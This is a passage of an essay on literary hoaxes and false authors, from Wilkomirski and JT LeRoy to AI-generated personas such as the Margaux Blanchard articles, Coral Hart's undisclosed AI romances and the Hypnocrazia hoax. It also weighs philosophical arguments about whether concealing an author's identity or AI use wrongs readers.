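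The danger to individual survivors is easier to believe. *Holocaust Denial*, an April 1999 article in The Nation that defended Wilkomirski, cited a survey in which two out of three child survivors had been refused compensation because they couldn't prove their experiences. The article used the figure to excuse his lack of documents, but it works better as an argument against him, because survivors with true stories and no documents have the most to lose when a moving, undocumented story turns out to be false. It is unknown whether any official rejected a claim because of *Fragments*.

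Some scholars think *Fragments* still has value as testimony. Michael Bernard-Donals argues that traumatised people often can't recall events accurately, so testimony should be judged by whether it lets a reader glimpse a trauma rather than by its accuracy. The suffering behind the book was probably real, since even Wilkomirski's harshest critics accept that he had a wretched childhood. Gross and Hoffman reply that, on this view, any powerful novel would count as testimony and nobody could tell a false account from a true one. They are right about testimony as evidence, because a book can express its author's pain without giving readers any reason to believe that a guard in Majdanek did what it describes.

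Wilkomirski may not have been lying. Maliszewski, like Gross and Hoffman, thinks he had probably convinced himself that his story was true, with the help of therapy to recover lost memories and a library of more than 2,000 books on the Holocaust. If so, his testimony was sincere but false, and survivors were no better off than if he had lied.

### The friends of JT LeRoy

Publishers sold JT LeRoy's first book, *Sarah* (2000), as a novel, which didn't depend on its author being real, but readers had also heard his life story. He was supposedly a former child prostitute from West Virginia who had been homeless and addicted to drugs in San Francisco and was HIV-positive. In fact Laura Albert, a writer from Brooklyn who was about 40 when the hoax was exposed, wrote the books and imitated his accent on the telephone. Savannah Knoop, the half-sister of Albert's partner, Geoffrey Knoop, played him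 in public in a wig and sunglasses. Geoffrey Knoop said the hoax began in 1996, when Albert wanted to talk to the novelist Dennis Cooper and worried that he wouldn't be interested in a woman in her thirties.

Cooper soon spoke to the boy often and recommended him to editors. Other novelists gave him advice on his drafts, and film and pop stars offered emotional support. LeRoy's agent, Ira Silverberg, told the New York Times reporter who exposed Knoop that people had believed "we were supporting a person". In *The Unmasking of JT Leroy*, St. John (2006) thought that the people most affected were perhaps those who had gone out of their way to help a troubled young man.

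When New York magazine first named Albert as the likely author in October 2005, a journalist friend who had interviewed LeRoy twice wrote to defend him. They had exchanged hundreds of emails and spent hours on the phone, and she had met him in person. *Here's the letter I wrote to New York Magazine* (2005) cites his love of her mother's baklava as evidence that he was real. She had been talking to a real person, and some of the affection may have been mutual, but the damaged young man she had given her time to and wanted to help did not exist. Susie Bright, who had once edited LeRoy, called the deception "a cruel con" in a post quoted by CJR's *To Be Or Not to Be* (2006).

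The hoax also harmed people who had lived through the kind of history Albert gave LeRoy. Mattilda Bernstein Sycamore, a survivor of incest who had also worked as a hustler, turned to LeRoy's second book for catharsis and found it "strangely disembodied and voyeuristic". In *Designer Impostor*, Sycamore (2006) objected less to LeRoy's nonexistence than to his eagerness to confirm that abuse destroys people. LeRoy also used his history to promote cosmetic laser treatment. In a San Francisco magazine column, he compared the treatment to healing old injuries that therapy couldn't reach, and the doctor's spa had a full-page advertisement nearby.

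The only party to win damages was the company Antidote International Films, which had bought the film rights to *Sarah* and spent $110,000 on the project. In June 2007 a federal jury in Manhattan decided that Albert had defrauded Antidote and awarded it that sum plus $6,500 in punitive damages. The judge later added nearly $350,000 for legal fees, according to The Advocate's *JT LeRoy creator told to pay triple legal fees* (2007). ABA Journal's *NYC Jury* reports that Albert's lawyers had argued that Antidote paid for the rights to a novel and received them. The company's lawyer answered that she had crossed a line by signing contracts under the false name.

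Albert said she had adopted male identities to cope with being abused as a child. Outside the court, she warned that the verdict endangered any artist who uses a pseudonym, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LeRoy found to be fraud*. Her fear seems exaggerated, because an ordinary pen name doesn't come with an invented illness, a stand-in and a life story that a producer wants to film. The verdict did nothing for LeRoy's friends, who, unlike Antidote, had no contract or expenses to show a jury.

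### The Hiroshima poet who never lived

During the 1990s, American and British magazines published poems presented as translations of work by Araki Yasusada, a postal worker from Hiroshima. His biography said that the atomic bomb killed his wife and one daughter, that another daughter died of radiation sickness, and that he died of cancer in 1972. *Araki Yasusada*, a contributor's page from Conjunctions, one of those magazines, now describes him as non-existent and presumably the invention of Kent Johnson, an American literature professor. Johnson denied inventing him until his own death in 2022. In 1996 he told the magazine Lingua Franca that the real author was a dead former roommate, whose name was itself a pseudonym. *Turning Japanese* (Nussbaum, 1996) reports that he had given several editors different answers.

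The critic Marjorie Perloff found so many mistakes in the Yasusada manuscripts that she thought the author wanted to be caught. Yasusada supposedly attended Hiroshima University in the 1920s, but it opened in 1949. In 1967 he was reading a book by Roland Barthes that came out in 1970, and scuba divers appear in a poem he dated 1925. In *In Search of the Authentic Other*, Perloff also asked why editors who printed him had shown so little interest in real Japanese poets. American Poetry Review gave Yasusada a special supplement, but the only other contemporary Japanese poetry it had published in translation in 15 years was a group of Hiroshima poems that filled two short pages.

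Not every Yasusada poem necessarily displaced one by a survivor. Perloff thought most of the survivors' short poems more notable for their subject than their quality, and *Longing for the Real*, a Boston Review reply to her essay, questioned whether Hiroshima had produced any poetry that met current standards of excellence. Editors with those tastes might have printed another American instead. The loss is clearest in First Intensity, a magazine that included Yasusada in a special Hiroshima issue in 1995. Its editor, Lee Chapman, had set those pages aside for the subject, and told Nussbaum she was "livid" that someone had filled them with invented material while real survivors were still alive.

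The hoax also misinformed readers about Japan. John Solt, a professor of Japanese culture, pointed to a line about flowers "obediently bowing", when bowing in Japan is a greeting, not a sign of submission. Another reply to Perloff, in Boston Review, called the hoax "yellowface" and accused Johnson of reviving the stereotype of the deferential Asian.

Miller calls such cases intercultural hoaxes, in which authors assume a racial or ethnic identity that isn't theirs. These hoaxes tend to produce stereotypes because the author has to satisfy editors who know little about the group and are looking for what they expect to find. Yasusada's poems read like an American experimental poet's, with a tragic life story added, and LeRoy's life seemed to Cooper almost taken from one of Cooper's own novels. Real members of the group are less likely to match such expectations. The maker of an AI persona can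 go further and test several identities on the public, as Sienna Rose's maker seems to have done.

### Margaux Blanchard

Between April and August 2025, at least six British and American publications ran articles by a freelance journalist called Margaux Blanchard, and each article made the next pitch look safer to editors. Business Insider published two personal essays in April, one about working from home as a parent and the other about having a first child at 45. SFGate, a Californian news site, ran a feature on Disneyland's "superfans". In May Wired published an article about couples who married inside video games such as Minecraft, and Naked Politics, a British site for young people, published one on teenagers waiting for mental health care. Cone Magazine ran a piece about streetwear brands, and Index on Censorship, a free-expression magazine, ran one about the dangers facing journalists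 in Guatemala.

Wired became suspicious first. Days after publication, Blanchard couldn't supply the details its payment system required and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. An editor ran the article through two AI detectors, and both rated it as probably human. Staff then examined its contents closely and concluded that it was an AI fabrication. Tobitt's *Wired says 'AI-written' story did not have 'proper fact-check process'* quotes a statement in which Wired admitted that the article had not been properly fact-checked. But when Wired withdrew the article two weeks after publication, its note to readers mentioned only "editorial standards". Other editors had no warning, and Blanchard kept pitching.

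In early August she offered Jacob Furedi, the editor of a new magazine called Dispatch, a report from Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado where people supposedly trained for death investigations. Furedi could find no such town, because it doesn't exist. She replied that Gravemont "doesn't advertise itself" and that she had pieced the story together partly from public records requests. He asked to see the requests, and she ignored the question. Furedi accused her of fabrication on 15 August and alerted Press Gazette.

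Press Gazette's reporter searched for the people in Blanchard's articles and could trace almost none of them. The reporter found no sign of Jessica Hu, the Chicago "digital celebrant" in the Wired piece. Kayla Reed was described as a Disneyland influencer with more than 100,000 followers, but a woman found under that name had 230. Business Insider deleted both essays within two and a half hours of Press Gazette's inquiry on 19 August, and Cone removed its article the same day. Press Gazette published the story, *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles* (Tobitt, 2025), on 21 August. Index on Censorship was already taking its article down, and Naked Politics and SFGate soon removed theirs.

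More editors then came forward. One had turned down a Blanchard pitch and, to be helpful, made up an example of the kind of source the magazine wanted. Blanchard wrote back promising to interview that source. Another editor had asked Blanchard for work samples and received two academic papers with her name pasted over the real authors' names.

This evidence shows beyond reasonable doubt that the articles contained fabrications and that someone was deliberately deceiving editors, but it doesn't show who. MediaPost's *'Wired' And 'Business Insider' Take Down AI-Generated Articles* noted that it was unclear whether Blanchard was a real person. The case for AI use is strong but circumstantial. Furedi thought the pitch read like ChatGPT, Wired and Index on Censorship both concluded that AI had written their articles, and a correspondent who agrees to interview an editor's made-up example is behaving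 much like a chatbot. The two detectors' results suggested otherwise, but Wired's staff disregarded them after checking the article's details.

Business Insider found other cases like Blanchard's and removed dozens more personal essays in early September. The Daily Beast's *Top News Site Deletes Dozens of Articles After AI Scam Probe* counted at least 34 under 13 bylines, while a Washington Post report relayed by Slashdot put the number at 38. Some writers had contradicted themselves about their families. *The fake writers behind those pulled Business Insider essays* (Roush, 2025) reports that "Tim Stevensen" had two daughters and a son in one essay and only sons four months later. Others had supplied photographs taken from elsewhere online. Business Insider searched tens of thousands of records and still could not say whether the writers had used AI.

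Other invented witnesses reach readers through real journalists. Earlier in 2025 Press Gazette found that news outlets had been quoting "experts" who answered reporters' requests with AI-written comments, sometimes under names that were probably fake, to win publicity for a brand. Steve Dinneen, the London editor who unmasked the chicken-shop reporter "Joseph Wales", asked colleagues whether they had received similar pitches. In City AM's *Mass hallucinations*, an editor at a British tabloid describes "a blizzard" of them. Stealing a working journalist's name also harms that journalist, but an invented name is enough to mislead readers.

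The harm to Blanchard's readers depends on the article. Couples who believed in a Minecraft wedding lost little. A woman deciding whether to have a child at 45 might reasonably give some weight to a contented mother's account, and a teenager waiting for treatment might take hope or despair from the experts in Naked Politics. The Guatemala article could do the kind of damage Lipstadt fears, because journalists there who describe real threats need foreign readers to believe them. These harms are possible, but no injured reader has come forward. The editors' losses are better documented but small, such as the £75 that Naked Politics paid.

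### When a novel borrows a voice

Novelists and poets often speak as people they are not, and readers don't usually consider this false testimony. Johnson had done so in 1986, when the journal Ironweed published his poems in the voice of a Hiroshima survivor under his own name. Many of the same verses later appeared, altered, among Yasusada's. In the 1970s David Dwyer, a young American poet, sent poems in the voice of an older woman to Aphra, a feminist journal that was looking for work by older women, and it printed two of them under the woman's name. The editors were furious when they found out. Dwyer later published the poems as his own work and won a prize for the collection. In both cases the imagined speaker caused offence only when presented as the author.

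AI makes this distinction harder to apply. Suppose a publisher has an AI system write a novel narrated by a young man who leaves Eritrea, crosses the Sahara and spends months in a Libyan detention centre. The book is labelled a novel and sells badly. A year later the publisher reissues the same text as a memoir by "Samuel", with a generated photograph of him. Readers of the first edition may have picked up wrong ideas about Libya, as they might from a careless human novelist, but they knew that no particular person had lived through these events. Readers of the second edition believe that Samuel paid a smuggler and saw a guard beat a prisoner. They might donate to a campaign in his name or change their minds about asylum law.

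Even an accurate memoir would mislead readers, because they would count Samuel as one more witness. Suppose the system drew every scene from published accounts by real refugees. The memoir would then describe the centre more truthfully than Frey described his jail. But if 20 refugees have described the centre and the system blends their accounts into a 21st, the new account only appears to add evidence. If one of the 20 was mistaken, Samuel may seem to confirm the mistake. Wilkomirski's scenes probably gained credibility in the same way, because they resembled the survivors' books he had been reading for decades. A prosecutor who wanted to find the guard would also be unable to question Samuel.

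Calling the book a novel on its cover doesn't rule out deception either. The publisher could keep the word and add a biographical note saying that Samuel had made the journey himself. Albert did roughly this with *Sarah*, and readers and film producers relied on the note. Fiction is a good defence for an AI system's imagined narrators, but not for false claims about who imagined them.

### What carries over to AI personas

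When an AI persona claims to have had cancer, fled a war or watched a riot, its testimony is false, however well written and even if everything it says about cancer in general is correct. The old hoaxes were false in almost the same way, but their defenders had an excuse that is missing here. Frey really had been an addict, and Albert and Wilkomirski apparently drew on real childhood suffering, so defenders could say that the pain was genuine even if the facts were not. There is no pain behind an AI persona's story except perhaps its maker's, and a maker who wants to testify to that can do so in his own name.

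Wilkomirski's case also shows that not meaning to lie is no defence. A language model can generate a sentence about "my chemotherapy" without anyone deciding to deceive, but a patient who relies on it is misled just as badly as if someone had meant to deceive them.

AI-written prose is not in itself false testimony. A refugee who dictates her story to a chatbot and lets it tidy the grammar is still a witness, because she made the journey and can answer questions about it. An AI system can also report truthfully what patients have said about a treatment, as long as it attributes the experiences to them. Wired's detectors tested how the text was written, but the falsehood is about whether the person exists. Even an accurate detector would have flagged the refugee's account and passed one by a fabricator who typed every word himself.

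Facts outside the text usually exposed the fakes. Ganzfried used Swiss records of Grosjean's birth and childhood. The New York Times noticed that LeRoy had written about four travellers to Disneyland Paris but claimed expenses for three. A payment form and a map exposed Blanchard. Furedi took some comfort from this and told Tobitt that a writer might fake an opinion piece or an essay on mental health, but not a report that involves going to a place and talking to people. He is probably right about places that an editor can look up. But an editor can't look up how a mother felt about working from home, and Business Insider reported after its search that all the suspect pieces were first-person essays.

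## Whether a good work excuses a false author

A memoir loses its authority when its author turns out not to exist, but a love song or a romance novel asks for much less belief. Someone who enjoyed one may not care who made it. Defenders of concealment have their best case here, and it goes like this:

1. The value of a work lies in the work itself, in its words, notes or paint.
2. The maker's identity is no part of the work.
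3. So people who enjoyed a work under a false name have lost nothing.
4. An act that costs people nothing does not wrong them.

If all of this is true, someone who credits novels to an invented author does not wrong readers who like the books. The argument covers only audiences, since rival writers could still lose sales to a book that every reader loved.

### The poems of Ern Malley

James McAuley and Harold Stewart, the poets who invented Ern Malley, believed that admirers of avant-garde verse could no longer tell it from nonsense. To prove it, they spent an afternoon in October 1943 at an army barracks in Melbourne taking phrases from whatever books they had to hand, including a dictionary and an American report on draining mosquito swamps. They avoided any consistent theme and wrote bad lines on purpose. They posted the poems to Max Harris, the 22-year-old editor of the Adelaide magazine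 Angry Penguins, with a letter from Malley's fictional sister, who wrote that Ern had died at 25 and asked whether the poems were any good. Harris thought they were superb and devoted an issue to them in 1944. The Sydney press soon exposed the hoax, and McAuley and Stewart declared that the poems had no literary merit.

Many good judges have found merit in the Malley poems. The British critic Herbert Read told Harris that he would have been fooled too, and that the hoaxers, McAuley and Stewart, had produced some genuine poetry without meaning to. The American poets John Ashbery and Kenneth Koch reprinted Malley in their magazine Locus Solus in 1961, and a Penguin anthology of modern Australian poetry included his complete works 30 years later. McAuley and Stewart had assumed that poems thrown together by people who didn't mean them must be worthless. If Malley's admirers are right, a work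 can be better than its makers intended or believed.

Even so, the maker can be part of the work. One Malley poem complains that the mind ignorantly repeats other people's visions, and its speaker calls himself "the black swan of trespass on alien waters". This would be a painful admission from a dying young man who had taught himself to write. Knowing that two hoaxers wrote it with a pile of open books turns it into a joke about what they are doing, and arguably a better line. Readers who know the story therefore get a different poem from the one Harris printed, though the words are the same. Most of Malley's later admirers have known the story, so their pleasure is poor evidence that the author's identity makes no difference.

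The hoax also harmed Harris. South Australian police prosecuted him for publishing indecent matter, and a detective testified that he didn't know what "incestuous" meant but thought there was something indecent about it. The magistrate fined Harris £5. The police might have left an obscure magazine alone if the hoax hadn't made it famous.

### Two decisions about the Goncourt

The Prix Goncourt, France's most important literary prize, can go to the same author only once. Romain Gary won it in 1956. By the 1970s many critics thought his best work was behind him, and he began publishing novels as Émile Ajar, supposedly an unknown writer living abroad. The second, *La Vie devant soi* (1975), is about an Arab boy in Paris and the elderly Jewish woman who brings him up. It won the Goncourt, and Gary's young relative Paul Pavlowitch played Ajar for the press. When Ajar tried to turn the prize down,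 the president of the Goncourt academy, Hervé Bazin, replied that it voted for a book, not a candidate, so an author could no more refuse the prize than refuse to be born. Gary killed himself in December 1980 and left a confession, *Vie et mort d'Émile Ajar*, published the next year.

Romain Gary's hoax as Émile Ajar is the strongest case for the defence of concealment. The novel was just as good after the confession, and readers still love it. The false name arguably also improved the critics' judgement, because it made them judge the writing instead of Gary's reputation. Gary recalled that when people suspected him of being Ajar, a literary insider dismissed the idea on the grounds that Gary was finished as a writer. Some orchestras audition players behind a screen for a similar reason.

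But Gary broke a rule that existed to benefit other writers. If he had followed it, somebody else would have won in 1975. Readers who pictured Ajar as a young exile were wrong about his life but right that a human had written the book.

The Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien based his acclaimed first novel, *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was that or die"), partly on his own life. It follows a man's journey from Haiti to Canada. An X account alleged that AI had written nearly all of it. On 25 September 2026 the academy removed the book from its longlist, saying its role was to honour literature written by humans, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Top French literary prize drops novel over AI allegations*. Orélien denied using AI and called the campaign against him racially motivated. His French publisher, Grasset, which had reportedly paid €300,000 for the rights, said it had "absolute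 trust" in him.

The evidence grew stronger in October. An outside party analysed his working drafts for his Canadian publisher, Boréal, and found traces of AI tags in the metadata of some files. Reuters' *Canadian publisher says Thelyson Orelien used AI to write award-winning book* (2026) reports that Boréal called his assurance that he had never used such tools "proven false", ended its relationship with him and will not reprint the novel. But Boréal also said that it would probably never know how much AI had contributed. The Straits Times' *Canada publisher says novelist Thelyson Orelien used AI to write novel* (2026) notes that Orélien maintains he finished a first draft of more than 300 pages in 2019, years before ChatGPT existed. Revising a real draft with AI could have left the same traces.

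The academy's president, Philippe Claudel, defended the exclusion in an interview with the French radio station RTL, citing strong suspicions of AI use and revelations of plagiarism. Journalists had found that a 2013 newspaper column by Orélien was almost entirely a lightly edited translation of someone else's article, and that his 2010 novella contained phrases from a book published half a century earlier. RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026) quotes Claudel as saying that everything pointed the same way whichever AI detector people used. But AFP had reported in September that different detectors gave different results. The metadata is therefore better evidence than the detectors, though it can't show that AI wrote most of the book.

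Bazin's answer of 1975 can be reconciled with the academy's statement of 2026, although voting for a book seems to imply that it doesn't matter what wrote it. Bazin was dealing with an author who didn't want the prize, at a time when nobody had to specify that novelists were human. The rule against winning twice also shows that the academy always cared who the author was. A prize is partly a reward to a person, so judges can consistently love a book and refuse to honour it. Ordinary readers have no reward to hand out, so a defender of concealment can say that Bazin's answer is right for them.

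### Coral Hart's readers

The most outspoken defender of this view today is a South African romance novelist who calls herself Coral Hart. In an AFP interview carried by The Straits Times, *370 books in 20 months* (2026), she said that she had published 371 titles since February 2025, more than four a week. Hart chooses the concept, style, characters and chapter outlines, and her system then drafts the whole book in one sequence. AI edits the draft for problems such as dropped plot threads and characters whose eyes change colour. A human proofreader then does some rewriting and removes remaining "AI tells". She estimates that she has sold more than a million books, and she had earned more than $1 million in 2026 by October.

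Hart mentions AI only when a sales platform requires it. In November she told the Guardian that she advises other authors not to disclose it either, according to *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), a page by Entangled Text, which sells AI writing tools. The same page reports that the German publisher Rowohlt had cancelled its edition of Orélien's novel because it believes undisclosed AI use undermines authorship.

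She argues that readers lose nothing, for two main reasons. Romance readers are "buying a feeling, not a book", she said on a podcast summarised in PublishDrive's *Brave New Bookshelf Episode 64*, so a book that gives them the feeling gives them what they paid for. She also points to sales, since people return rubbish books instead of reading them. Discussing Orélien, whose novel critics had praised, she asked AFP whether people who hate a book only after learning about the AI really hate the book or just hate AI.

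The first reason is a good one for the kind of books she writes, since someone who reads several romances a week to relax may rarely think about the author. But her sales show only that people like the books when they don't know how she made them, not that they wouldn't mind knowing.

The reasons people in the trade give for hiding AI suggest that many readers would mind if they knew about it. Hart told the New York Times that she keeps quiet because of a strong stigma around the technology, according to Gizmodo. Elizabeth Ann West, who co-founded a publishing house for AI-generated novels, told the same newspaper that "if you hide that there's A.I., it sells just fine", as The Decoder reports. West's own books carry a disclaimer on Amazon. If readers didn't care who or what wrote a book, hiding the AI would not increase sales.

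Hart could answer that the stigma is a prejudice, so readers who never learn about the AI are better off because they can enjoy a book they would otherwise have rejected unread. She makes this point in her question about Orélien, which assumes that a reader could dislike only the book or the technology. But a reader who likes a novel and has no strong view of AI can still resent the seller for deciding what readers should be allowed to know.

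Hart's openness in interviews doesn't help such a reader much. She shows her face and describes her method, and has received death threats as a result. But she publishes under at least ten other pen names, 21 in all according to Entangled Text, so someone who has read about her and wants to avoid her books can't identify them.

### What knowing the origin changes

The philosopher Alfred Lessing's essay *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?* (1965) is the classic defence of the idea that a work's origin makes no difference to its beauty. It discusses Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter who in the 1930s produced a picture of Christ at Emmaus that the leading expert on Vermeer declared a Vermeer masterpiece. A Rotterdam museum bought it and crowds admired it. Van Meegeren confessed to his forgeries in 1945, when he faced a charge of selling a national treasure to the Nazi leader Hermann Göring and defended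 himself by admitting that he had painted it. Lessing argued that the confession changed nothing a viewer could see. If the Emmaus picture was beautiful before the confession, it was still beautiful afterwards, and critics who suddenly found it ugly were being snobs.

People who cite Lessing in defence of concealment have to ignore the second half of his essay. He thought the forgery was flawed because it lacked originality. Van Meegeren, in the twentieth century, could only repeat a way of painting that Vermeer had worked out in the seventeenth. Lessing saw this as a failing in the painting's place in the history of art, not in its looks. He therefore believed that part of a work's value depends on who made it and when, which is enough to refute the claim that all of its value lies on the canvas.

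Nelson Goodman, in *Languages of Art* (1968), disputed even the part about looks. Suppose a Rembrandt and a perfect copy hang side by side, and you know which is which but can't see any difference. Goodman argued that your knowledge still affects how the pictures look to you now. It is evidence that there may be a difference you could learn to see, so it gives you a reason to look harder and a distinction to train your eye to make. Van Meegeren's fakes fit this account well. Experts judged each new "Vermeer" by comparing it with the accepted ones, and once those included a van Meegeren, the next van Meegeren looked more convincing. When the experts grouped all of his paintings separately, the likeness among them became obvious, and people now find it hard to believe that the fakes fooled anyone.

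Goodman thought that forgery works differently in different arts. Nobody can forge a known poem, because any correctly spelled copy is the poem, but somebody can falsely attribute a new one. His argument about learning to see applies to false attribution too. Readers who know that one AI system wrote a set of novels can compare them and may notice that the heroines all pause in the same way before a kiss. Readers who meet the novels under 21 names have no reason to compare them. If unlabelled AI prose becomes common enough, it will also join the examples people use to judge what human writing sounds like, much as the fake Vermeers changed the standard for Vermeer.

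This proves only so much about machine-made work. Hart's proofreader is paid to remove the marks that Goodman's patient reader would learn to find, and the models are improving, so in time there may be few marks left. Goodman could reply that nobody can know this in advance. That gives critics and scholars a good reason to want the truth, but it matters little to someone who will read the book only once. Knowing the origin can also make people see faults that aren't there, a risk that experiments with AI labels have examined.

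Denis Dutton had a different reply, which doesn't depend on anyone seeing or hearing a difference. In *Artistic Crimes* (1979) he asked readers to imagine a thrilling recording of a difficult piano piece by Liszt, and then to learn that an engineer had sped up the tape. The recording sounds the same as before, but listeners had been admiring a pianist's skill, and no pianist had played that fast. Dutton argued that every work of art is in this sense a performance, someone's achievement in solving problems with particular materials and limits, and that a forgery misrepresents what its maker achieved. A very similar real case came to light in 2007. The husband of the English pianist Joyce Hatto had released other people's recordings under her name, altering the speed of some of them, and critics had praised her astonishing range.

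AI-generated work fits Dutton's account better than a forged Vermeer does, since van Meegeren at least had to paint well. Suppose a song generator produces a flawless soprano line that lasts 40 seconds without a breath. A listener who believes a woman sang it is mistakenly amazed by her breath control, because the software doesn't breathe. Similarly, computers have played chess better than any human for decades, yet people still follow human championships. A player who secretly consults an engine is cheating even if every move is excellent, because the moves alone don't settle what the player has achieved.

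Dutton's view gives no reason to look down on machines. When Claude signed its proof about invariant subspaces, mathematicians could admire the argument knowing what had produced it. Hart's production line is also an achievement, because it took considerable organisation. Her readers would be wrong only if they credited her with a different achievement, such as writing every sentence herself.

How much a false author matters depends on whether the audience is admiring an achievement. Fans of a singer and readers of a literary novel usually are. People who play music to cover the noise of a dishwasher are not, so they have little to complain about under Dutton's argument. The claim that the maker is no part of the work is therefore false for much of what people call art, but close to true for music and fiction used mainly to create a mood.

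### Being wronged without losing anything

Even if Hart is right about one of her readers, who wanted a feeling, got it, and doesn't care about achievement, someone could still have wronged that reader. In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed on his own clean sheets and leaves no trace. You lose nothing and may never find out, but he has still wronged you, because you have the right to decide who sleeps in your bed.

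Deception can work in the same way. A waiter tells a vegetarian that the soup contains no meat when the stock is beef. She enjoys it, her health doesn't suffer and she never learns the truth, but the waiter has made a decision that was hers to make. Immanuel Kant thought this was the basic fault in a false promise, since the person who receives it can't agree to what the promiser is really doing. Christine Korsgaard developed the point in *The Right to Lie* (1986), arguing that people can't consent to a transaction if someone has hidden from them what kind of transaction it is.

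On this view, the test is whether the maker relied on a false belief to get people to do something they might otherwise have refused to do, not how the audience felt afterwards. West's remark about sales describes such a case. If a book sells when its publisher hides the use of AI and doesn't sell when the publisher mentions it, some buyers paid only because they didn't know.

A strong reply in defense of concealment is that authors have often hidden facts that would have put readers off. Charlotte Brontë and her sisters published as Currer, Ellis and Acton Bell because they suspected that reviewers were prejudiced against women. Some of their readers would presumably have refused a woman's novel, so by the same test the Brontës wronged them, which almost nobody believes. If readers had a right to every fact that might change their minds about buying, no writer could keep anything private.

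So the principle needs narrowing. A reader who refuses novels by women is treating women unfairly, and has no claim to information that would help him do it. Someone who refuses novels drafted by software may be mistaken about their quality, but her preference concerns how the product was made, like a preference for hand-knitted jumpers or free-range eggs. Sellers may think such preferences silly, but they aren't entitled to deceive the buyers who hold them. Hart might say that the stigma is unfair to her personally, since she plans the books and has been abused over them. That is a good reason to keep her real name secret, but not much of a reason to hide the method, because she could keep the pen names and add a line about AI to each book.

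The principle also makes the wrong a matter of degree. Silence about AI use in a cheap romance is at most a minor wrong, because buyers have little reason to assume anything about how the book was drafted, and it becomes less serious as readers come to expect AI in the genre. A false biography is worse, because someone wrote it to make readers believe in a human author. Flatly denying AI use to a reader who asks is worse still, because she has shown that the answer matters to her. So a listener who became a fan of The Velvet Sundown's Gabe Farrow has a complaint against the band's makers, even if he still listens to the songs.

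### Counterfeit people and red flags

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the harm extends well beyond the people who are fooled. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023), an essay in The Atlantic, he compared AI systems that pass for human beings to forged banknotes. The comparison shows a weakness in the defence of concealment. Everyone who holds a good forged note gets full value for it as long as nobody spots it, but governments still punish forgers because money works only while people can take it without checking.

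Dennett argued that people find it hard not to treat anything that talks sensibly as a person with beliefs and wishes, a habit he called the intentional stance, and that AI systems can exploit this habit on an enormous scale. As these systems multiply, he warned, people will either be manipulated or stop trusting strangers altogether, and democracy depends on citizens who can inform and trust one another. He called counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and wanted governments to outlaw both making them and passing them off as real, with severe penalties for company executives. He also wanted AI output to carry a mark that ordinary devices could recognise, much as photocopiers recognise a pattern on banknotes and refuse to copy it.

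The argument is most persuasive about software that converses. A fake friend who argues about an election, or asks for money, can exploit a person's trust in a way that a recorded song can't. A song is also still pleasant to listen to when people doubt its origin, whereas a banknote is useless without their confidence. Even so, AI personas in music have already done a small harm to honest musicians by bringing some suspicion on them. A writer for The Atlantic, for example, wondered whether the singer Johnny Delaware, who had deceived nobody, was real.

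Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist, had proposed a milder rule several years earlier in *Turing's Red Flag* (2016), named after a British law of 1865 that required somebody to walk in front of a motorised vehicle with a red flag. Under his rule, designers should make an autonomous system unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and the system should identify itself at the start of any interaction. His reasoning is simpler than Dennett's and doesn't depend on a threat to democracy. People adjust their behaviour to what they think they are dealing with. A driver at a junction may rely on eye contact, and an online poker player wants to know whether the opponent is a program. Machines should therefore identify themselves, since this is easy to do and a mistake can be harmful.

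The two parts apply differently to creative work. A novel doesn't interact with anyone, so the duty to identify itself at the start fits a persona that answers fan mail better than it fits a book. The duty not to be mistaken for a human would cover both. A line on an album page also wouldn't slow anyone down the way the original red flag law did when it held vehicles to walking pace. Critics can point out that Parliament had abandoned that law by the end of the century because it held back a useful technology, but a label doesn't impose the same restriction. Sellers' real fear is that fewer people will buy labeled work, which is a reason to tell buyers.

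Privacy is a more serious objection to both proposals. Someone fleeing a violent partner may want to publish under a false name with a generated face, and a dissident may have even better reasons to do so. The documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020) shows a way to meet this objection. Its makers used AI to replace the faces of gay people escaping persecution with those of volunteers, and told viewers that they had done so. A label can state that a face or voice is synthetic without revealing who is behind it, and neither Dennett nor Walsh needs more than that. A stricter system that made people prove they were human before publishing would be dangerous, since the proof could be traced to them. Both proposals would still allow ordinary pen names, because the person behind one is real.

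Satire is harder to protect because a label at the start spoils the joke. A parody politician or a spoof guru often works best in the minute before the audience realises. Dennett's comparison with counterfeit banknotes offers a partial answer. Nobody prosecutes the makers of Monopoly money, and satire that any attentive reader can recognise isn't counterfeit either. This answer doesn't cover hoaxes that work only if people believe them for a time, and the hoaxers say that being believed is their purpose.

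### The philosopher of Hypnocracy

In early 2025 a small Italian press, Tlon, was promoting *Ipnocrazia* ("Hypnocracy"), a book by Jianwei Xun, a Hong Kong philosopher living in Berlin. Xun argued that figures like Donald Trump and Elon Musk rule by multiplying stories rather than suppressing the truth. They produce so many competing accounts that people fall into something like a trance and stop asking which is true. European newspapers and magazines discussed the idea, and some treated Xun as an important new thinker. In April the Italian magazine L'Espresso revealed that he didn't exist. Andrea Colamedici, an Italian philosopher who co-founded Tlon and was credited as the book's translator, had produced the book in long exchanges with Claude and ChatGPT. He described the project as a philosophical experiment and a kind of performance that subjected readers to the manipulation the book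 described.

This has some merit. A reader who learns that she has repeated the ideas of a nonexistent expert on manipulation understands the subject better than she would from an honest essay. The revelation also made Xun an openly fictional author, as the July biography did with Gabe Farrow. Xun's argument about competing stories is as good or bad as it was before, because it rests on reasons that readers can assess for themselves, not on anything he claimed to have witnessed.

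But that last point also counts against the experiment. McAuley and Stewart expected Harris to praise nonsense, and they sent him what they took to be nonsense. Colamedici, a philosopher, worked on his text and didn't write nonsense, so editors who found it interesting may have been right. The hoax showed only that they didn't check the author's biography, which editors rarely do for a published writer, and a much smaller and shorter experiment could have tested their credulity. The choice of a Hong Kong thinker also resembles the intercultural hoaxes, since a European audience may have found a critic from elsewhere more intriguing than another Italian.

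Revealing a hoax also repairs less than its authors tend to assume. It corrects the belief only for people who hear about it, so those who read a review in February and missed the news in April still think that Xun exists. It can't give anyone back the choice they would have had at the start, just as the napping stranger can't put things right by leaving a note. A revelation can show that the deception had a purpose, and a good purpose may justify a small wrong, as it does when a journalist goes undercover. But this holds only if the deception is necessary, it falls on the people whose conduct is in question, and the author is committed to ending it.

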